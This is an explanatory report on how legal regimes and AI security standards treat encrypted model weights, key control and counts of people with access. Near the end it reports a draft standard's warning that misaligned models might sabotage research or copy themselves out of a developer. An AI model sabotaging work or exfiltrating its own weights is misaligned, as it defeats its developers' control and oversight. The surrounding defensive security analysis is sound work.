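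The bureau's reasons were much the same as the general reasons for guarding weights. It warned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. It chose training computation as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

The control was narrower than a worldwide licence requirement suggests:

- It excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best published one, since anyone could use the published model instead. As open models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed ones.
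- The bureau would normally refuse licences for most destinations but approve them for 18 listed ones, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom.
- Companies headquartered in the United States or those 18 places could receive weights without a licence, even at sites in many other countries, if they followed specified security measures.
- Employees of such companies were exempt from the licence requirement for deemed exports. A foreign engineer at an American developer could therefore have read plaintext weights in California without a licence.
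- Customers abroad could still use the models through applications and programming interfaces, on which the rule placed no new restrictions.

The rule therefore focused on where companies stored weights and who received them, and let the developer decide which employees had access. It would have had little effect on the invented company's count under any of the three rules.

The rule also left the encryption exception in place. In the part of the regulations containing sections 734.15 to 734.19, it amended only section 734.9, to cover foreign-made chips and models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. A developer could presumably have stored qualifying ciphertext of a controlled model in Brazil without a licence, provided it kept the keys in its home country. To run the model there, it would have had to decrypt the weights on a Brazilian server, which the exception does not clearly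 allow.

### What applies to weights in late 2026

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it left it in the regulations. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear afterwards whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance were still valid. In April 2026, the bureau's text of the regulations still included the provision on foreign-made weights, even though the government had said it would not enforce it.

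The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said "has never been enforced". Two law firms, Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), report that the new rule removes ECCN 4E091. Holland & Knight reports that it also removes section 734.9(l), the provision on foreign-made weights.

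The US control list therefore has no entry specifically for the weights of advanced models in general. Unpublished weights may still count as technology or software under the export regulations, which give the designation EAR99 to any item that they cover but do not list. Companies can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed destinations or prohibited recipients, or for certain uses, such as weapons programmes. A model built for military purposes could also fall under the ITAR.

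It is unclear whether model weights count as technology or software under export rules. The withdrawn rule classified them as technology, under ECCN 4E091, but described AI models as software programs, and no current entry settles the question. The difference matters for foreign employees in the United States because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of software that computers run.

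The new rule may also restrict models indirectly, through the chips they run on. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the centre gives companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip capacity. That equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 units each, a level at which the bureau's strictest chip controls apply, or fewer faster chips.

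Holland & Knight reports that the requirement extends to a data centre with a non-Chinese customer that is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (The US government now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) If an American developer served a Chinese company from rented servers in a third country, the chips in those servers could therefore fall under the control, even though the weights never left the developer's possession.

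This departs from earlier guidance. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a third law firm's analysis, quotes the bureau's earlier statement that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale also questions whether the bureau has legal authority for everything in the new rule, noting that a bill to extend its powers to remote access has not become law. If the rule survives, US export law in late 2026 will cover who may use the computers running a model in more detail than who may hold its weights.

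### Payment cards: who can reach both file and key

The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the major card companies, sets the security standard for businesses that handle card data. The council says that encryption alone does not generally place card data outside the standard. A shop that encrypts its customers' card numbers and holds the keys must still meet it.

The standard lists several cases in which systems or encrypted data remain in scope:

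- systems that encrypt, decrypt or manage keys
- encrypted data that the business has not isolated from those systems
- encrypted data on the same device, or in the same environment, as its key
- encrypted data that an organisation can reach if it also has access to the key

A service provider that only stores data encrypted by someone else, and cannot decrypt it, may be able to treat that data as out of scope if it meets the council's conditions. The council places responsibility with whoever can decrypt the data or affect its security.

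The last item on the list resembles rule 2, since both concern whether one party can reach both the file and the key. But rule 2 applies to individual people and the last item applies to organisations, so a company has access to both even if its storage team and key team never share permissions. The test also goes beyond current permissions by including whether the key is in the same environment. At LastPass, one engineer's vault gave access to both the backup storage and its decryption key, a connection that a test based only on where the company kept the files would have missed.

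If a developer's weights were card data, a cloud provider that stored only the ciphertext might fall outside the standard. A provider that also ran the key service would find this much harder to argue, because it would manage the keys as well as hold the ciphertext.

### Health records: duties without a key

The US Department of Health and Human Services reached the opposite conclusion about storage providers in its 2016 guidance on cloud computing. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, imposes duties on "business associates", companies that handle patient records for hospitals, insurers and other health organisations. The department says these include cloud providers that store the records in encrypted form without having the key.

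Its reason is that encryption protects only confidentiality. A provider without the key can still delete the only copy of a patient's records, let malicious software corrupt them or lose them in a fire. Any of these could leave a doctor without a usable record in an emergency.

If the provider has no key, it and the hospital divide the duties differently. Where only the hospital decides who can view the records, the hospital's login controls may satisfy some of the access requirements. The provider must still protect the systems it controls, including the tools its administrators use to manage storage, and must report security incidents to the hospital.

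Under the same body of law, the key does matter when someone steals records. Health organisations must notify patients about breaches of "unsecured" records. Properly encrypted records count as secured if the thief did not also obtain the key, and the department advises keeping decryption tools on a separate device or at a separate location from the records. A hospital might therefore have no duty to notify patients about a stolen encrypted backup, even though the provider that lost it was legally required to protect it.

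This test can fail because a thief may get the key after the company has judged the stolen copy safe, as happened at LastPass.

### Defence contracts: encrypted information stays controlled

The US Defense Department is even stricter. Its contractors handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of military equipment. The department says in its guidance on the cybersecurity certification it requires of contractors that CUI remains CUI after encryption.

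Encrypted CUI remains CUI because encryption is one of the safeguards the rules require, and applying a safeguard does not remove the need for it. Information normally stops being CUI when an authority with power over it removes the designation, and a contractor cannot remove it by encrypting the information. Otherwise, a contractor might put ciphertext on an unprotected server and argue that the remaining rules no longer applied.

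In practice, this mainly affects cloud providers. The department's standard contract clause requires a contractor that stores this kind of defence information with an outside cloud provider to make sure the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the moderate level of FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. Because encrypted CUI is still CUI, this requirement applies even if the provider has no key.

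This approach is the closest to rule 1, but it does not imply that everyone holding the ciphertext can read it. It requires protection for the file in case the other safeguards fail, for example because a key leaks or an employee misconfigures the encryption. The department also does not have to examine each contractor's key management before deciding whether its rules apply.

### European personal data: the same file, two answers

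European Union data-protection law applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The same data may therefore be personal for one organisation but not for another, depending on whether each can identify the person.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each commenter's name. Only the SRB had the information linking the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

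The court made two points that matter here:

- Coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. If the recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The SRB's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the authors, so it could not rely on Deloitte's inability to do so.

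The court set aside a lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

The case concerned comments that Deloitte could read but could not link to their authors, so it did not decide how the law treats encrypted data. A cloud provider that holds encrypted files without a key knows even less than Deloitte did, and could argue that the contents are not personal data in its hands. That argument is plausible but not settled. The provider would have to show that it could not reasonably obtain the key, which would be difficult if it ran the key service. Its customer, which can decrypt the files, remains responsible for them either way.

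In recommendations adopted in 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted strong encryption as a safeguard for backups stored outside the EU if the company controls the keys itself or leaves them with a trusted party in the EU or a country with adequate data protection. The Board found no effective technical safeguard for cases where a foreign cloud provider must process the data in readable form and its government has excessive powers to demand access.

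This may matter for weights too. In December 2024 the board said regulators could not assume that a model trained on personal data was anonymous, because someone might be able to extract information about people from it. If a model's weights contain personal data, a developer that stores them with an outside company has to consider who holds the key, both to comply with data-protection rules and to prevent theft.

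### File, key or both

These regimes differ in how they treat an organisation that stores an encrypted file and has no means of decrypting it:

| Regime | What it looks at | Result for the organisation storing the file | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules (EAR) | Both | No release or export if the conditions are met | Stopping disclosure to foreign persons |
| US arms-export rules (ITAR) | Both | No export or release if similar conditions are met | Stopping disclosure of military data |
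| Payment-card standard | Both | May be outside the standard | Assigning duties to those who can expose card data |
| US health law, duties of providers | File | Still has legal duties | Protecting availability and integrity as well as secrecy |
| US health law, breach notices | Both | No duty to notify patients if the key is safe | Warning people whose records someone may read |
| US defence information | File | Must still meet federal security requirements | Keeping safeguards in place until the information loses its designation |
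| EU definition of personal data | Each holder's means of identifying people | May not be personal data for that organisation | Assigning duties to those who can identify people |

Rules meant to prevent disclosure can reasonably excuse someone who holds only ciphertext, because that person can't read the data. For the same reason, the rules have to be strict about who has access to the key. The export exception doesn't apply if a third party has the means of decryption, even when the file is stored in an acceptable country.

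That exception isn't justified in rules about availability and integrity, because an administrator who can delete a hospital's encrypted records can harm patients without reading them. Similarly, a developer's storage engineers could destroy an encrypted weight file even though they do not have access to it under rule 3. Rule 3 measures the risk of theft, so a company that also worries about sabotage needs a separate list of people who can alter or delete the file or its keys.

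Rules can assign duties for encrypted data to whoever can decrypt it or to whoever holds it. The card council assigns them to those who can decrypt, since card data is useful to a thief only in readable form. The Defense Department assigns them to anyone holding the file, so it does not have to judge every contractor's keys, but providers must protect ciphertext that they may never be able to read.

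One file can fall under several of these rules at once. Suppose a defence contractor encrypts technical drawings that are both CUI and subject to the EAR, stores them in London and keeps the only keys in Virginia. Storing the drawings in London is not an export under the export rules if the other conditions are met, but they are still controlled under the defence rules, and the company storing them must meet the federal cloud requirements.

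## What AI security standards and developers say about keys and access

Unlike most legal rules on encrypted data, AI security standards deal with model weights directly. They generally call for encryption but differ over whether to restrict people who hold the file, people who control the key, or people who can reach the plaintext.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the terms SL1 to SL5, which later standards have adopted. A system at each level should stop a stronger class of attacker than one at the level below, and each level includes the measures of the lower levels. For example, SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, while SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

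| Level | Encryption and keys | People |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of which account had access and when |
| SL2 | At least 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system that requires authentication | Relevant employees, including the full development team |
| SL3 | Separate machines for weights and keys, shared with no less secure program | No direct read access, even for authorised users; limits of 100, 50 and 20 people for different kinds of work |
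| SL4 | A TEE that generates the key and never releases it | No individual or pair can physically reach the machines without further approval |
| SL5 | Weights on an isolated network or inside HSM-like devices; no way to recover a lost key | Nobody works with the system alone |

RAND's access rules cover what it calls sensitive interactions, which include direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. A key policy is such a file, so the rules apply to anyone who can edit it, even someone who has never decrypted anything.

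The numerical limits at SL3 are harder to interpret. The strictest allows up to 20 people "the ability to make copies of the weights", which could mean permission to copy them or the power to obtain that permission. Before the invented company adopted attested key release, 20 of its employees had permission to fetch and decrypt the file, so it met the limit on the first reading. It exceeded the limit on the second, because 60 people had the power to obtain that permission.

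The company would have failed SL3 on other grounds anyway. At that level, RAND calls for several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights, and for authorised staff to work through software that does not give them the weights themselves.

Two other SL3 rules suggest that RAND does not count storing ciphertext as access. One allows a developer to keep weights with a cloud provider if the provider's network is dedicated to sensitive data. The other prohibits third-party services from having access to the weights. A developer can follow both rules if the provider holds only ciphertext, but would struggle to follow both if the provider also ran the key service.

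### Limits on how much each person can take out

RAND's limits on people's access depend on how much data each person can extract. One of its SL3 options lets researchers run any code on the weights, on a server that restricts its total output. RAND suggests a limit such as 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model.

It also suggests limiting each approved researcher to 1 gigabyte a month and capping the number of accounts at perhaps 50. The two suggestions conflict for a model of that size. If all 50 accounts used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave the server each year, or 60 percent of the model's size.

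A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that a model stored with only 4 bits per weight still performs decently, and that a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the file. On that assumption, 50 colluding researchers could take the useful part of a one-terabyte model in two months, while one researcher would need more than eight years.

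At SL4, the limit on data leaving the protected area applies to every outgoing connection, and hardware enforces it. RAND gives 5 percent of the weights' size per year as an example but says more research is needed to set the figure. Some experts it interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

### Removing people's control over keys

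Because SL4 confines the key to a TEE, control of the key passes to the people who can change the program inside the TEE. RAND requires that this code be audited and signed, that it output only the model's response, and that at least 24 hours pass before anyone can change the code that handles the weights. The delay gives other staff time to notice a malicious change that an intruder proposed and approved overnight with two stolen logins.

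RAND says the trusted execution environment (TEE) should also resist physical attacks, and acknowledged in 2024 that TEEs on GPUs did not. TEE.fail has since shown that TEEs on server processors are vulnerable to them too.

At SL5, RAND bans every alternative way to obtain a key, so if someone loses the password or security device, the data cannot be recovered. The rule is severe for an asset that costs tens of millions of dollars to produce, but a recovery system would need administrators, each of whom could also obtain the plaintext.

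One of RAND's two storage options for SL5 puts the weights, not just their keys, inside an HSM-like device. The device would run and fine-tune the model but have no function for outputting its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and said SL5 was not yet achievable.

A later, less specific RAND list of controls for model weights includes hardware-based encryption, role-based access, and a central inventory of production models, but no control governing who holds the keys. A company could follow the whole list and still let one administrator control both the storage and the key policy.

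### The NSA and CISA guidance on hardware security modules

In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners tell organisations to encrypt model weights in storage and keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) "for later on-demand decryption".

The guidance also calls for strong authentication and access controls. These matter because, as the Adobe case showed, an HSM does not stop an intruder who has taken over an authorised machine.

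NSA wrote the guidance for owners of national security systems and for defence companies that deploy AI built by someone else. They are in the same position as the bank that runs the invented company's model. If the bank owns both the encrypted file and the HSM, this arrangement does not solve the developer's problem, because it protects the weights from outsiders but not from the bank.

NSA also recommends isolating the stored weights "aggressively", for example in a protected vault, in a separate restricted zone or with an HSM. This limits who can get the file at all, which is the concern behind rule 1. The agencies restrict access to both the file and the key, so an attacker who gets past one restriction must still get past the other.

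NSA advises irretrievably deleting models or cryptographic keys when a model is no longer in use. It also advises keeping backups that nobody can alter, depending on the system's requirements. A company that backs up its encrypted weights this way may be unable to delete an old copy when it wants to. It could still make the copy unreadable by destroying the key, as long as the key is not stored in the same backup.

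### The European code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it agree to protect their models throughout the models' lifetime. *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, describes the aim as preventing unauthorised release, access or theft.

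According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the measures a company needs depend on a specified "Security Goal". These measures include protecting unreleased model parameters, preventing unauthorised network access and guarding against insiders. The first applies only to unreleased parameters, since published weights can no longer be kept secret.

An organization with a duty to guard against insiders cannot rely on rule 2 to comply, because the rule leaves out encryption key administrators who could grant themselves permission to decrypt.

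*Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document hosted by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how a developer might turn these duties into policy. Its safety measures closely match those ALLAI describes, and its security measures for unreleased weights include encryption.

The code also says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. If TEEs for large models become routine, a key service whose security depends on trusting every server administrator may no longer be good enough, even if it was when the company signed the code.

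### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. The draft, version 0.1, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It is meant to defend against a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

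The draft keeps all work on the most sensitive models within a network that has no outside connection. Part of that network, called a Weight Enclave, contains every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training, inference and fine-tuning. A Weight Enclave is an isolated section of the network inside one building, not a single TEE like the similarly named AWS Nitro Enclave.

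Only tested and signed code may run where the weights are stored, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. Researchers experiment on the wider network, where they can use a model without holding its weights.

Inside the Weight Enclave, Thiergart and colleagues do not trust the host, the ordinary server that contains the AI accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). Each accelerator keeps its keys in a secure component that the host cannot access. When encrypted data arrives, the process is as follows:

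1. The host passes the ciphertext to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator blocks the host from the memory it is about to use.
3. It decrypts the data and runs the approved code.
4. It encrypts anything that has to leave.
5. Only after finishing the encryption does it let the host use that memory again.

The order is important because if the accelerator decrypted the data first, an administrator could read the plaintext before the host was blocked. The accelerator also controls the block, so an administrator with full control of the host cannot remove it. At the invented company, this would exclude the 40 server administrators even if they had defeated the processor's TEE.

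Thiergart and colleagues judge that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs do not meet this standard. Blackwell relies on a TEE on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, but the draft calls for the accelerator to do both. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Because chip designers need years to add such features, developers should, under the draft, negotiate with manufacturers before a design is final. One of the draft's open questions is whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

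Signed code is not sufficient either, because an attacker who controls the host might combine approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that leaks data. The draft suggests having the accelerator's firmware check the sequence of operations, or allowing only larger combined operations that someone has verified as a whole. It leaves open whether either method is practical for training and research.

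### Guarding ciphertext as well as keys

The SL5 draft treats possession of ciphertext as a danger in itself. Ordinary American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets require special physical protection only for cables that carry unencrypted traffic. The draft requires it for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area, encrypted or not. The cables must run through hardened conduits or carriers with alarms.

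Connections between sites also need two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product would not be enough to expose the data. The draft still lists as an open question whether even several such devices can protect any long-distance connection against a state attacker.

This doubt is a good reason to protect the cable. Even if the cipher is unbreakable, the encryption device may have a flaw, and someone who secretly records the ciphertext can wait for that flaw to be discovered.

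The draft also limits how fast data, encrypted or not, can leave a Weight Enclave, using hardware that an intruder cannot reconfigure through software. Moving a full set of weights to another site therefore requires encrypted physical media, which guards can accompany and staff can count.

The rate limit keeps the large model file from leaving, and protected storage has to do the same for the 32-byte key, so an attacker needs both to fail. The rate limit depends on the model being much larger than its legitimate output, so a small but dangerous model would need other protection.

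### Two people for every key operation

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job a sensitivity level from 1 to 5, based on its access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure. Level 5 is for weight custodians. Someone who runs security-critical systems can also receive a high level, even if they never open the weight file. Thiergart and colleagues set no maximum number of people with access.

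The draft emphasises dual authorisation for operations on the weights or their keys, and for weight operations at least one of the two people must be a level 5 custodian. It suggests enforcing dual authorisation through split knowledge, in which no individual has the whole secret. In a simple version, the system generates a random number a of the same length as the key k and computes b = k XOR a, where XOR compares two strings bit by bit. One person receives a and the other receives b. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, but together they give k = a XOR b.

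If the invented company applied dual authorisation to all 10 people who control key release, and none could bypass it, no single person would count under rule 3. But any of the 45 possible pairs could still collude. If 3 of the 10 were custodians and every operation needed at least one of them, only 24 pairs could. A published count of zero would be accurate under rule 3 in both cases, but it would not show this difference.

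The draft also treats AI models as possible insiders, which a count of people would miss. It warns that misaligned models might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, though this version contains no measures designed specifically against them. A developer that gives an AI agent a login with permission to edit key policies should list that login with the human administrators.

### What developers publish

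The industry's shared advice is less demanding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in backups with a strong standard such as AES-256, and encrypting them in transit. The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, based the document on information its members had published and on discussions with their security experts.

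The Frontier Model Forum also recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks, and that companies divide tasks so that no individual or team can alone carry out operations with a broad impact. Applying both principles to key policies would remove people who can edit a policy alone from the rule 3 count. But the brief does not explicitly apply them to keys. It does not specify who should hold the keys, give a number of people with access or define how to count them.

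These are recommendations, so they do not show what any member does. The same is true of the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, but Thiergart and colleagues say that the people listed do not necessarily endorse it.

Individual companies' statements are also hard to convert into a count. Anthropic mentions two-party authorisation and Google describes running Gemini on customers' own servers, but neither statement shows who can change the rules for releasing a key.

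Among these standards, only RAND's sets specific limits on the number of people with access, at 100, 50 and 20. Each limit applies to a particular kind of work, which makes them more informative than a single total.

### Evidence for a claimed number

Suppose a developer did publish a figure. An outside checker would need five kinds of evidence to test it:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
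|---|---|---|
| Storage permissions | Who can fetch the file through the storage system | Who already has a copy elsewhere |
| Key policies and the people who can edit them | Who can decrypt now, and who can grant themselves that right | Who saved a data key earlier |
| Key-use logs | Which logins had a key used, and when | What the recipient did with the key or weights |
| Approved measurements and their signers | Which programs can receive the key, and who can approve another | That an approved program has no flaw |
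| Inventory of plaintext copies | Where the company knows it has readable weights | That no other copy exists |

The records of storage permissions and key policies have to cover the same date. If the checker examined storage permissions in March and key policies in June, someone might have had storage access only in March and key access only in June. The checker also needs the history of changes between inspections, since an administrator could remove a permission shortly before an inspection and restore it afterwards.

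The reliability of logs depends on who can alter them. For SL2, RAND calls for logs that users can add to but not edit. For SL4, it suggests sending logs to a separate network through hardware that carries data in only one direction, so that an intruder on the main network cannot change them.

The SL5 draft calls for tamper-evident logs of attestation checks. One common method computes each hash from the current entry and the previous hash, so H₂ = Hash(H₁, entry 2), H₃ = Hash(H₂, entry 3), and so on. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash. Someone who controls the entire log could change an entry and recalculate the later hashes, so whoever checks the log should keep a recent hash outside the company.

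The checker has to connect the hash in each approved measurement to reviewed source code, ideally by rebuilding the program. The hardware needs testing too. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that they block the host from accessing their memory and reject unsigned firmware. A passed test is evidence only about the sample and the features tested, so an untried attack could still succeed.

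Outside reviews of cloud products can help the checker decide where to look. For instance, NCC Group warned about the debug check in Google's Confidential Space, so the checker knows to look for the relevant line in a developer's policy. The checker still has to read the developer's own settings to see whether the line is there.

The inventory is the weakest evidence because it lists only the copies the company knows about. At SL2, RAND asks companies either to use technical controls to prevent unapproved copies or to search for them regularly. A checker should ask for both the search results and a list of the machines searched, since a search that omitted researchers' laptops would miss any copies there.

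A single overlooked copy of the weights can put a company over RAND's limit of 20 people able to make copies. If the invented company claimed that 10 people had access, but the checker found unencrypted weights on an old research server with 12 other administrators, the total would rise to 22. The company would then exceed the limit even with a perfect key policy.

The checker can also test the claim directly. RAND's SL3 includes attacks by an expert outside team that receives employee logins, the system's design and its code. The team could take one login from each group that the company says has no access and try to obtain the plaintext, much as Datadog tested Azure's Key Vault Contributor role. Obtaining it would disprove the company's claim for that group, but a team that fails may have missed a way in.

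None of these tests covers the cloud provider's own staff, so the checker should report those people separately, as an unknown number.

Publishing all this evidence would be a mistake, because attackers could use a list of people who can obtain the weights to choose their targets, as the LastPass attack showed. For SL4, RAND tells companies to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive. A developer could instead give the names and policies to the checker in confidence and publish the number of people with access, the date of the count and the definition of access it used.
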